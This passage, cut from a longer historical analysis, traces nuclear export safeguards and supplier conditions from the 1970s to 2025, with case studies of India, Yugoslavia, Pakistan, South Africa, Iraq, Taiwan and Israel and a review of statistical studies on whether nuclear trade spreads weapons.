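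The model agreement does provide for special inspections. If the IAEA decides that the state's information and explanations, together with routine visits, are not enough to do its job, it can, after consulting the state, ask to see other records or places. If the state refuses, the agency's board can declare that it cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, and report this to the UN Security Council. The agency has rarely used this power. In 1993 it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste, and North Korea refused.

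The 1971 model covered many more plants than item-specific safeguards did, but gave inspectors less freedom inside each one. It also tied the agreement to NPT membership, which a state can leave on three months' notice.

### The American law of 1978

In December 1976, Canada made NPT membership or equivalent full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales. The U.S. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which became law on 10 March that year, went further because it also affected existing customers.

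Some of its conditions applied almost immediately. Before licensing an export, the NRC had to find that safeguards would cover the item and that the buyer would not use it in an explosive or for explosives research. The buyer also had to guard it properly and obtain American consent before passing it on or reprocessing the fuel.

After a grace period, the full-scope condition applied to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would take place on or after 10 March 1980. The President could waive it if refusing an export would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. Congress then had 60 days to block the export.

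New agreements for cooperation had to contain the full-scope condition from the start. They also had to require safeguards on the supplied items for as long as the buyer held them, even if the agreement ended. This was useful because a state leaving the NPT could otherwise have ended its full-scope safeguards, and inspections along with them.

The act left old agreements in force but required the President to begin renegotiating them at once. An old agreement was of little use to a buyer if the NRC could not license shipments under it, so a customer that had met all its commitments could still lose its fuel supply for refusing to accept a new one.

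Congress treated Euratom more leniently. Groups of nations that agreed to negotiate were exempt for two years from having to accept the American veto over retransfer and reprocessing, and the President could then extend the exemption a year at a time.

In return, the act promised a reliable fuel supply to countries with acceptable non-proliferation policies. It also directed the President to seek an international fuel authority and a reserve of low-enriched uranium. Governments never created the authority, so customers got the new conditions without the main benefit. A passage in a House committee print from the same U.S. Congress describes a mood of "quiet rage" in partner countries over renegotiation and includes the question of whether the United States still honoured the "sanctity of contracts".

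### The Tarapur dispute

India could cite a particularly strong contract. The 1963 agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), bound the United States to sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed, up to a net 14,500 kg of uranium-235. India promised to run the station only on this uranium and material produced from it. The arrangement was to last until 1993.

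Tarapur had two General Electric reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts of electricity. India owned the fuel it bought, but could reprocess it in an Indian plant only if the Indian and US governments both determined that safeguards would work there. The United States had first option on any plutonium beyond India's peaceful needs.

The IAEA took over the safeguards on 27 January 1971, under a trilateral agreement much like Japan's. The first inventory listed the two reactors and 83 tonnes of uranium, almost all of it low-enriched fuel. As in Japan, the United States suspended its own inspection rights but kept its other rights under the original agreement, including its say over reprocessing.

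The trouble over fuel began after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. The Indian government told the Parliament of India (1981) that changes in American procedures had delayed deliveries since 1975. The two countries agreed on a delivery schedule in September 1976, but a shipment of 7.6 tonnes due a year later did not arrive. The Indian government told the Parliament of India (1978) that the United States had held it up while Congress considered the non-proliferation bill. President Carter promised the Indian parliament in January 1978 that fuel would come.

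The NRC's commissioners split evenly on the licence that April, so the decision went to Carter, who approved the shipment. His administration stressed that India had limited time. An NRC paper on the Tarapur licences quotes Joseph Nye telling Congress in May 1978 that a recipient must have all its peaceful activities under safeguards "within two years" to keep receiving American supplies.

India still refused. In 1980 it had two more applications pending, both filed before the September 1979 deadline, and the Carter administration argued that they fell within the grace period. The NRC disagreed and unanimously denied the licences. Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 against him, but the Senate let the sale stand by 48 votes to 46.

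One reason for the United States to keep supplying fuel was the spent fuel already at Tarapur. India argued that stopping deliveries would break the agreement and free India to reprocess the spent fuel without American consent. A cut-off was meant to put pressure on India, but it could also have ended American control over the plutonium in several years' worth of spent fuel.

The two governments avoided this by finding another supplier. In October 1982 India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of parliament, that the United States had proposed in July that France take over the American responsibility for the fuel. French uranium reached India in May 1983. Safeguards on the station continued, but India had obtained its fuel, with American help, without opening its other plants to inspectors.

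France took the same position as the United States ten years later, after joining the NPT. According to Business India (1993), France pressed India to accept full-scope safeguards and, when India refused, declined to supply fuel after the contract ended in October 1993. Some Indian atomic energy officials, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), thought the decision was a ploy to make India sign the NPT, but India did not sign.

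The trilateral safeguards agreement was due to expire with the 1963 agreement in October 1993. India and the IAEA kept the safeguards in place through two exchanges of letters until their new agreement, which did not include the United States, came into force on 1 March 1994. Under the IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994), inspectors continue to track the old material, and any plutonium made from it, with no fixed end date.

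The new terms were weaker in one respect. The 1971 inventory had listed the reactors as American equipment, but the 1994 agreement covers a plant only while it contains safeguarded material. In principle, India could have removed all such material from Tarapur and run the station on uninspected fuel.

Instead, India found more fuel that came with safeguards. In August 1994 it asked to extend the agreement to uranium from another state that required inspection, according to an exchange of letters published by the IAEA (1994). The letters do not name the supplier, but China, which had not yet joined the NSG, provided fuel soon afterwards. The IAEA had also cleared India's plan to use its own mixed uranium and plutonium fuel. Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) presented this as a sign that Washington had conceded India's right to reprocess Tarapur's spent fuel.

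That was premature. In 2010 American-origin spent fuel was still piling up at the station. Chellaney (2010) pointed out in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* that India could not reprocess this fuel until it had built a new plant for the purpose.

Safeguards at Tarapur therefore continued after the American and French fuel supplies and the original agreement had ended. The cut-off failed to open the rest of India's programme to safeguards. In 2009 India accepted a wider IAEA agreement for its civilian plants, but only after the NSG had exempted it from the full-scope condition in 2008.

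### Yugoslavia's protest over Krško

Yugoslavia's complaint was different because it had joined the NPT and already had full-scope safeguards. In August 1974 it bought a 632-megawatt power station from the American company Westinghouse, according to NEK, the plant's operator. By early 1978 the United States wanted new rights over the fuel before it would send any.

The old agreements gave the United States no veto over reprocessing and restricted retransfer of only the first load of fuel. The American negotiators wanted both kinds of control over all fuel used in the reactor, partly so that they would not have to reopen the subject when the new law's deadline arrived. *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Tarnoff)*, a paper on the dispute, says Yugoslavia saw these demands as "additional, unilateral and discriminatory conditions on existing agreements". Yugoslav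 officials also asked why they should promise more than India, which had stayed out of the NPT, exploded a nuclear device and was still being offered American fuel.

The question was reasonable, because the United States was holding up fuel for both countries even though Yugoslavia had opened its whole nuclear programme to inspectors and India had not. On reprocessing, however, the Americans were asking Yugoslavia to accept a limit, as India had done in 1963.

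The draft letters in Shea (1978), *Proposed Exchange of Notes with Yugoslavia*, show how the two sides settled the matter. Yugoslavia could store the spent fuel at home, send it to the United States for a fee if feasible, or reprocess it under international arrangements that both governments accepted. The effect was close to an American veto, but Yugoslavia did not have to describe it as one. The United States promised to treat Yugoslavia no less favourably than it generally treated its other partners.

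The licensing rules also applied to very small exports. A later NRC document concerns two applications to export neutron detectors to Krško. The detectors contained a total of 56.4 milligrams of uranium-235, and both applications had to meet the export criteria.

### The Warsaw statement, clause by clause

On 3 April 1992 the 27 members of the NSG adopted the full-scope condition together. The policy is in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (INFCIRC/405, 1992).

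Under the main rule, in clause (a), suppliers should not authorise the transfer of anything on the trigger list to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has "brought into force" an agreement covering all nuclear material in its "current and future" peaceful activities. Signing an agreement is not enough, and neither is accepting inspection of every existing plant. The word "future" excluded countries in the position of Argentina and Brazil in 1982, which were free to keep inspectors out of any new plant. The clause does not require the buyer to join the NPT.

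Clause (b), the safety exception, lets a supplier sell to a country without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, when it considers the transfer essential for the safe operation of an existing plant and safeguards apply to that plant. The supplier should tell the other members and, if appropriate, consult them, but it does not need their approval.

Russia used this exception in 2001 to justify sending fuel to Tarapur. Nearly all the other members objected, since a reactor that has run out of fuel can usually shut down safely, but Russia shipped the fuel anyway.

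Clause (c) exempts existing agreements and contracts but stresses the "importance" of bringing all supplies into line. According to notes that Stewart quotes, British officials understood this to mean that members would do so as soon as possible. The clause avoided disputes like those the 1978 act had caused with India and Yugoslavia, but it gave suppliers a reason to describe new deals as part of existing ones.

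Clause (d) lets any government add its own stricter conditions. The statement ends with an appeal to other exporters to adopt the same policy and a request that the chairman send the statement to the IAEA.

In 1993 the members wrote the policy into their guidelines, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. They exempted agreements and contracts made on or before 3 April 1992. For countries that joined later, the condition applies only to agreements made after they joined.

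### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It had contracted in 1991 to build Pakistan's first Chashma power reactor and signed for a second shortly before joining, so the group's rules allowed both. Both reactors came under item-specific IAEA safeguards, while Pakistan kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors.

China then agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma, in a deal that became public in 2010, and two much larger ones near Karachi. Construction of a fifth Chashma reactor began at the end of 2024. China maintained that the later Chashma units came under a cooperation agreement with Pakistan that predated its membership. The United States and others replied that China had not mentioned further reactors when it joined.

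The reactor contracts all came after the NSG first met in 1975, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the Chinese contracts as older than the group. The date that matters is 2004, and even by that date China's case is weak, because clause (c) has no practical limit if a general promise of cooperation can cover any reactor that the parties think of later.

Nobody could settle the question, because the NSG is a voluntary body with no formal means of enforcing its rules. The other members could complain, but China completed the four reactors. All four are under IAEA inspection, so the outcome still differed from having no rules, but Pakistan obtained them without making any of the concessions that the full-scope condition was meant to require.

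### The Additional Protocol and the position in 2025–26

The full-scope condition is still in the NSG's guidelines and in the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures*. NPT members endorsed it at their 1995 conference. It now affects few buyers, because almost every non-nuclear-weapon state has joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. India is exempt, so the condition now mainly excludes Pakistan and Israel.

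The newer argument is over the Additional Protocol, a further agreement with the IAEA whose model text dates from 1997. The agency developed it after the discovery that Iraq, an NPT member with full-scope safeguards, had run a secret weapons programme. A state with a protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places beyond the strategic points, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal undeclared work.

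In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers sell equipment for civilian nuclear programmes only to countries that had signed the Additional Protocol. The argument for this condition is that full-scope safeguards work well on declared material but give much less assurance that nothing is hidden. Brazil, an NSG member with its own enrichment technology, opposed making the protocol compulsory. It argued that states had already accepted their obligations under the NPT, and that the nuclear-weapon states should disarm before asking others for more.

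The members compromised in June 2011 by tightening the rules for enrichment and reprocessing technology, Devraj reported. A buyer of that technology should have a protocol in force or, until it does, take part in a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. This wording accommodated Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other. For ordinary reactors and fuel, the NSG still requires only full-scope safeguards.

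Some suppliers also require an Additional Protocol. Australia requires one from non-nuclear-weapon states that buy its uranium. The United States required one in its 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, but American law does not require one in every such agreement. When the United States and Saudi Arabia announced in November 2025 that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation, Saudi Arabia had full-scope safeguards but no protocol. Insisting on one might have sent the Saudis to another supplier, but dropping the demand would make it harder to require one of the next buyer.

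### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Three countries that had long refused full-scope safeguards accepted them before the Warsaw statement, so it is doubtful that their acceptance was a success for the suppliers. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and Argentina and Brazil signed a full-scope agreement with the IAEA that December.

American pressure on South Africa over fuel in the 1970s and 1980s did not stop it from building six nuclear weapons with uranium it had enriched itself. It obtained fuel from Europe for its Koeberg power station. The government dismantled the weapons as the Cold War ended, Cuban troops left Angola and white rule neared its end. These changes explain its decision much better than a wish to buy reactor fuel does.

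Argentina first responded to supply restrictions by becoming more self-sufficient. In 1983 it announced that it had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and its officials said unreliable American fuel supplies were one reason. Relations with Brazil improved after both countries returned to civilian rule, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. The IAEA agreement built on that arrangement.

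Suppliers probably had some influence on Argentina and Brazil's decision to accept full-scope safeguards. West Germany, Brazil's main nuclear partner, began requiring them in 1990, so both countries could see that they would lose trade if they refused. They accepted the safeguards before joining the NPT, which Argentina did only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In their case, at least, the suppliers' condition mattered independently of the treaty, because it gave governments that were already abandoning their nuclear rivalry a commercial reason to let the IAEA verify the change.

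Elsewhere, whether a state met the condition mostly depended on decisions it had made for other reasons. Countries that joined the NPT met it automatically, and those determined to keep a weapons option paid more for their fuel, built their own plants or found another seller.

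## Whether supplier safeguards prevented diversion

South Africa made the material for six nuclear weapons while IAEA inspectors were visiting its imported reactors and finding nothing missing. The inspections may have worked as intended, but they did not stop the country from building nuclear weapons.

Whether that counts as success depends on what safeguards were for. At a minimum, they should keep a buyer from diverting the supplied item or material made with it, and reveal an attempted diversion early enough for other governments to stop it. Supplier agreements included no broader promise, but the governments that wrote them wanted above all to prevent new nuclear arsenals.

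In two of the best-known cases, India and Israel made plutonium in imported reactors that had no regular safeguards, so neither case tests whether inspection works.

### India's CIRUS reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply its heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons well enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, so India did not need enriched fuel from abroad. India promised both governments to use their supplies only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained the right to send inspectors.

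Reactors of this type can make plutonium well suited to bombs if the operator removes the fuel early, because the fuel's plutonium is then mostly plutonium-239, with little of the heavier isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, Canadian experts told American diplomats that the fuel had been in the reactor briefly enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium, and that India could make up to 12 kg a year. That is one and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity.

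Canada and the United States saw the danger several years before India's 1974 nuclear test. Around September 1970, Canada stopped receiving statistics on India's plutonium production, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. The State Department gave a similar warning that October. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Post-Mortem on 1974 Indian Test Criticized Intelligence Community Performance* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, records these exchanges. India did not accept the American view that its promise ruled out "peaceful" explosions.

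Without inspectors, both suppliers had to guess what India was doing. Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. In August 1972, American intelligence put the chances that India would decide to test at "roughly even". A review after the test criticised the analysts for waffling and found that the Nixon administration had given the subject low priority.

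India exploded its nuclear device on 18 May 1974. In a cable sent the same day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) warned that the United States had "a problem" with India if the plutonium came from CIRUS, which it did. *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), in Foreign Policy, still described India as the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes.

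CIRUS is good evidence that a promise without inspection is weak. But inspectors could not have settled the main dispute, which was whether an explosion could be peaceful, so Canada and the United States needed clearer wording in their agreements as well as access for inspectors. Inspection probably would not have kept India from a bomb permanently. In 1985 India started up Dhruva, a larger plutonium-producing reactor that it had built itself and kept closed to inspectors. Safeguards on CIRUS would probably have delayed an Indian explosion by some years, since India would have had to build such a reactor sooner or find another source of plutonium.

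### Israel's two reactors

Israel had two reactors. The small American one, at Nahal Soreq, was under safeguards. France agreed in 1957 to help build the larger one, near Dimona in the Negev desert, and helped Israel build an underground reprocessing plant there. Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water for the reactor in 1959. Norway obtained the right to inspect but used it only once in the early years, before the reactor started up.

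After the United States learned of Dimona in 1960, President Kennedy pressed Israel to let American scientists visit. They went roughly once a year until 1969, reported no evidence of weapons work, and never found the reprocessing plant. The visits were short, and Israeli officials decided what the scientists saw. The Americans left no seals or cameras behind, so they could not tell what happened to the fuel between visits.

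American intelligence had largely concluded by the end of the decade that Israel had nuclear weapons or could soon assemble them. The public learned much more in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the underground plant to the Sunday Times. Israel has never confirmed that it has a nuclear arsenal.

There is no public evidence that Israel diverted anything from the Soreq reactor. It had little reason to, because the Dimona reactor could make far more bomb material and was not under safeguards. Israel therefore probably complied with the American safeguards on Soreq, but they probably did almost nothing to prevent it from building a bomb.

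The visits to Dimona may even have done some harm. Inspectors reported no evidence of weapons work, which allowed American officials to say they had checked, but a few hours at a site with a hidden basement were not enough to rule such work out.

### South Africa's separate enrichment plant

South Africa bought its SAFARI-1 research reactor from the United States and its Koeberg power station from France. Both had been under item-specific safeguards since their construction, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The government made its bomb material at its own plant at Pelindaba, the Y-plant, which inspectors had no right to enter.

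According to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the first stages of the Y-plant began operating in late 1974 and the whole plant was running by March 1977. The plant produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, with a break of nearly two years because of technical problems. South Africa finished its first full-scale device in 1977, before it had any highly enriched uranium to put in the device. It had also drilled two test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert.

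Satellites, not inspectors, revealed South Africa's programme. In the summer of 1977 the Soviet Union and then the United States spotted preparations at Vastrap, and one American official said he was 99 per cent confident that they were for a nuclear test. International pressure made South Africa cancel the test, according to the Nuclear Museum, but the programme continued under a state arms company.

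The IAEA later found that uranium had moved from the secret plant to the inspected reactors, the opposite direction from the one safeguards are designed to catch. South Africa made some of its high enriched uranium into fuel for SAFARI-1 and mixed some with less enriched material to make fuel for Koeberg. Polity's *Looking back and forward as SA's SAFARI-1 reactor marks its fiftieth anniversary* (2015) describes SAFARI-1 as pretty much irrelevant to the weapons project. Nothing in the IAEA's findings contradicts this, though an anniversary article might be expected to say so.

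Foreign uranium did reach the Y-plant by another path. South Africa imported natural uranium for the plant until 1979 and some low enriched uranium for Koeberg in 1981, all without safeguards, and refused to tell the IAEA who the suppliers were. At least one exporter had therefore sold uranium without inspections, and some of it went into the plant that enriched uranium for the bombs.

The IAEA could examine all this because South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. Starting that December, a team of senior inspectors compared the Y-plant's accounts with its operating logs and electricity use, and tested samples of its output. The amounts of uranium-235 did not quite balance. The plant's managers had considered its waste almost worthless and had never measured it carefully, which the team thought might explain the discrepancy.

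The team also asked to see Vastrap, where it found a corrugated metal shed about twenty metres across with a large concrete ramp on the floor. It reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there, which was correct because South Africa had cancelled the test. But the September 1992 report did not mention a weapons programme.

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built a small nuclear deterrent and then destroyed it. *在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an account by three IAEA officials, gives the number of devices as seven, though only six were complete. The IAEA then added weapons experts to its team. Its accountants had received full cooperation and had probably got the quantities right, but their job was to check that all the uranium was there. It was up to South Africa to explain what the uranium had been for.

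### Iraq's plan to seize inspected fuel

Iraq had accepted full-scope safeguards under the NPT but violated them. In the 1980s it worked secretly on several ways to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors saw the declared reactors and fuel stores but had no access to the surrounding buildings.

The Soviet Union and France had supplied those reactors. Israel had bombed the largest, the French Osirak reactor, in June 1981, but Iraq still had highly enriched uranium fuel from both countries. Inspectors checked the fuel about twice a year.

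After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraqi leaders ordered a crash programme to make a single bomb from this fuel. Engineers were to extract the uranium between inspections, enrich part of it further and cast it into a weapon core by about April 1991. Inspectors came in November 1990 and found all the fuel in place. In January 1991 American and allied aircraft bombed Tuwaitha, which ended the plan.

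The IAEA learned of the order only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the programme's former head, defected. By then inspectors had accounted for the fuel and had it shipped to Russia.

Iraq did not complete a diversion of its main stock of imported fuel, but the inspections did little to prevent it. By the IAEA's estimates, a fully prepared state needs only one to three weeks to turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal parts for a bomb. Iraq was not fully prepared, but inspections six months apart still gave it time to make substantial progress before anyone noticed. Iraq might also have decided that discovery no longer mattered, since it already faced a war.

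Iraq also secretly irradiated uranium in an inspected, Soviet-supplied reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium, about a thousandth of a significant quantity. Inspectors discovered this, and the much larger enrichment programme, only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere.

### Taiwan's inspected reactor

South Africa's weapons programme avoided the inspected reactors, but Taiwan built its programme around one. Canada supplied the Taiwan Research Reactor in the late 1960s. It was the same model as CIRUS, but with IAEA safeguards. In a November 1972 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. They thought the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

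To use that plutonium, Taiwan needed a reprocessing plant. The record of its attempts to get one comes mainly from American cables collected in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). In October 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies about a plant. A visiting American team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and the foreign minister replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea.

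By the summer of 1976, American embassies were reporting new negotiations, and the head of IAEA safeguards, Rudolph Rometsch, had found signs of secret reprocessing work. The United States demanded that Taiwan stop, and in September Taiwan promised that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Within four months, American officials discovered that Taiwan's nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

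A more serious discovery followed early in 1977, when somebody, most likely an IAEA inspector, told an American official about an opening in the pool where the reactor's used fuel cooled. The opening was not under safeguards, so the operators could have removed fuel through it without the inspectors' knowledge. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide it. Inspectors had found no fuel missing by then, but the opening and other deceptions at the reactor made American officials doubt that promises about reprocessing were enough.

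That March the United States made much broader demands. It wanted Taiwan to shut the reactor down temporarily, stop all work that led to weapons material, hand over its plutonium, and put all its current and future nuclear plants under the terms of its agreement with the United States. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave way in April, so an agreement that had started as a condition on American supplies now covered all of Taiwan's nuclear plants. Few people at the institute knew the real reason for the shutdown, since the official explanation was routine maintenance.

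American teams kept returning, and in the summer of 1978 they found signs that a military research institute might be working on uranium enrichment. The United States protested again. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He was right, and the United States could do this because Taiwan relied on it for military protection as well as reactor fuel.

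Taiwan still tried again to develop a nuclear weapons capability. *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of a history of the programme, reports that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so. Taiwan did not want a stockpile and planned to leave the plutonium in used fuel, under safeguards, while engineers worked on a bomb design with computer simulations and conventional explosives. It also began building a secret plant to separate the plutonium.

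Safeguards would have served as cover, because inspectors could have reported truthfully for years that all the fuel was there. The programme would have broken its promises about the fuel only at the last moment, and the IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs one to three months to turn plutonium in used fuel into metal parts.

The plan failed because Chang Hsien-yi, the nuclear institute's deputy director, was informing the United States. He and his family left Taiwan in January 1988. American officials then insisted that Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing facilities and shut the reactor for good. In March, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant. Workers filled it with concrete, using most of the island's concrete production for a day. Burr describes the discovery more modestly, as a hot cell (a shielded room for handling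 radioactive material), and says Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there.

Taiwan passes even the strictest test, since it never built a bomb. It is less clear how much safeguards contributed to this. An inspector probably found the opening in the fuel pool, and that discovery led to the 1977 demands. But intelligence reports revealed the talks with European firms, and it took an informant to expose the last plant. David Albright, who co-wrote the Institute's history, told CNN in a story carried by ABC17 News that Taiwan's civilian cover stories were "unbelievably good".

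The Institute mainly credits American pressure for ending Taiwan's nuclear weapons work, and recommends similar pressure on Iran and other countries. The history is better evidence that pressure worked on Taiwan than that it would work elsewhere. Taiwan depended on the United States for both fuel and defence, yet it resumed the work after each promise to stop, and by 1988 the United States had been confronting it for fifteen years. A supplier with less to withdraw would have had a much harder time.

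### Small violations in American-supplied reactors

Other recorded violations took place at reactors the United States supplied. In each case below, scientists put undeclared uranium into an inspected research reactor and secretly extracted plutonium from the uranium.

| Country | Date of the work | Plutonium separated | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1982 | Under a gram | 2004 |
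| Romania | 1985 | About a tenth of a gram | 1992 |
| Iran | 1988–1992 | Well under a gram | 2003 |

All three countries belonged to the NPT and had full-scope safeguards. Romania's case became known because a new government reported what the old one had done. South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure, and disclosed its experiment only after it accepted stricter reporting rules.

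None of these amounts could have made a weapon. The largest was less than one eight-thousandth of a significant quantity, and the IAEA does not design its inspections to detect such small amounts. But separating a gram teaches chemists some of what they need to separate a kilogram. The delays of seven to twenty-two years also mean that other experiments of this size may still be unknown.

### Exported uranium that auditors could not locate

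The United States would have difficulty accounting for everything it supplied because it stopped tracking it closely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the records for its report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011).

In 1992, Congress ordered an account of all exported highly enriched uranium. The NRC estimated the following January that 17,500 kg was still abroad, but it could verify the location of only 1,160 kg, under 7 per cent. Its estimates matched those of its foreign partners in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight more the partner did not answer in time. The NRC said it was working to resolve the differences, but it never issued another report.

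The remaining 16,340 kg would have contained about 130 significant quantities of uranium-235 even if all of it had been enriched to only 20 per cent, the minimum for high enriched uranium. Much of it was more highly enriched.

Agreements generally let the United States ask for an inventory, but American officials rarely asked. By 2011 they compared records every year with only five partners. Japan's report was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom, which then covered 27 countries, was a single page. The main American database recorded exports but could not show where the material was. Australia reconciled its figures with every country that held its uranium and reported the results to parliament each year.

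The handover to the IAEA had made this harder to fix. IAEA inspectors check how much material a country has, not which country supplied it, and they keep the details confidential. An inspector might be satisfied that nothing was missing from a Belgian store without US officials knowing how much of the material was American.

The missing figures GAO reported are gaps in what the United States knew, not evidence of diversion. Most of the uranium was in countries whose material the IAEA or Euratom was checking. Over 10,000 kg of it was thought to be in reactor fuel in France, Germany and Japan. For roughly this reason, the energy and state departments and the NRC considered GAO's main recommendation, an annual comparison with every partner, unnecessary.

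Their argument is reasonable if a foreign government is the only worry, but material can also be stolen. American teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 to check how US material was guarded, and found that sites met international guidelines only about half the time. A later audit found eleven sites that no American team had visited for at least two decades. They held 2,261 kg of unused highly enriched uranium and 1,327 kg that had been in reactors, ExchangeMonitor (2015) reported. The United States also dealt with the problem by removing material. Between April 2009 and December 2013, the Energy Department exceeded its goal of removing or disposing of 1,201 kg of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, according to GAO.

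According to the 1965 hearings, officials in Washington compared every buyer's reports with American shipping records before each visit. By the 1990s they could not have done this for most of the uranium, and the United States seldom used the legal rights that its safeguards still gave it.

### What the statistical studies found

Several political scientists have compared many countries over several decades to test whether nuclear trade makes weapons more or less likely on average, which a handful of cases can't show. For each country and year, they record whether the country received nuclear help and whether it began or completed a weapons programme. They then use regression to allow for other influences, such as wealth and hostile neighbours.

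The most worrying evidence comes from Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help trains engineers and provides equipment, which lowers the cost of a bomb and makes leaders more willing to try to build one when they feel threatened.

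Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examined only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help designing a bomb, help building enrichment or reprocessing plants, or the supply of significant amounts of weapons-grade material. Countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In a 2010 exchange of letters with Fuhrmann in *International Security*, Kroenig disputed that ordinary civilian cooperation had a similar effect.

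Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such a programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that two political effects counteract this. The programme draws foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project more likely to be discovered, and it gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Taiwan fits both parts of this argument well.

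These results conflict less than they seem, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, which may cover anything from training to reactors, while Miller looked at power programmes. A country can sign many agreements and never build a power station. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow also found that the subject of the assistance matters. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), they studied the IAEA's own technical assistance and linked fuel-cycle projects to nuclear weapons programmes.

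All the studies of bomb-building rely on very few cases, because only seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000, counting India from 1974. Moving one of them to a different category, or changing the year its programme began, can noticeably alter the result. Some of the link that Fuhrmann found may also exist because weapons programmes led to the agreements, rather than the reverse. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help as cover, as Taiwan did.

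More importantly for suppliers, none of these studies directly measures what inspection adds, because they compare countries that received different amounts of help rather than the same reactor with and without inspectors.

### Why inspected countries may look better than they should

A comparison of countries that accept inspection with countries that refuse it would suffer from a selection effect. Governments with no interest in a bomb lose little by accepting, while those that want one have a strong reason to refuse. Countries that accept would therefore build fewer bombs even if inspectors never caught or deterred anyone.

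A hypothetical example shows how large it could be. In this example, ten of 50 countries want a bomb, and five of them get one whether or not anyone inspects them.

| | Accept inspection | Refuse inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Want a bomb | 2 | 8 |
| Do not want one | 38 | 2 |
| Build one | 1 | 4 |
| Share that build one | 2.5% | 40% |

Countries that refuse are sixteen times as likely to build a bomb, although inspection in this example has no effect at all.

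Selection effects can also make safeguards look worse than they are. The United States inspected Taiwan closely because it was suspicious. If suppliers concentrate on the countries most likely to cheat, the most heavily inspected countries will have the most violations. Nobody can count the governments that considered diverting fuel but held back because they expected to be caught.

The best evidence comes from countries that wanted a bomb and also had inspected supplies. If safeguards had no influence, some of these countries should have used the inspected material, since it was often the quickest source. South Africa and Iraq are especially informative because inspectors later saw records that governments normally keep secret. South Africa spent years building its own enrichment plant while it held imported highly enriched uranium fuel for its SAFARI-1 research reactor. Iraq spent most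 of a decade on enrichment and left its imported fuel alone until it faced war. Both choices suggest that inspection had some deterrent effect. But the two countries may also have pursued enrichment because a weapons programme needs a steady supply of material, which a few kilograms of research reactor fuel would not have provided.

### How often the inspected item was the source

Five countries have built nuclear weapons besides the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. None is known to have used material from an imported plant that was under safeguards.

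| Country | Main source of its first bomb material | Safeguards on that source |
|---|---|---|
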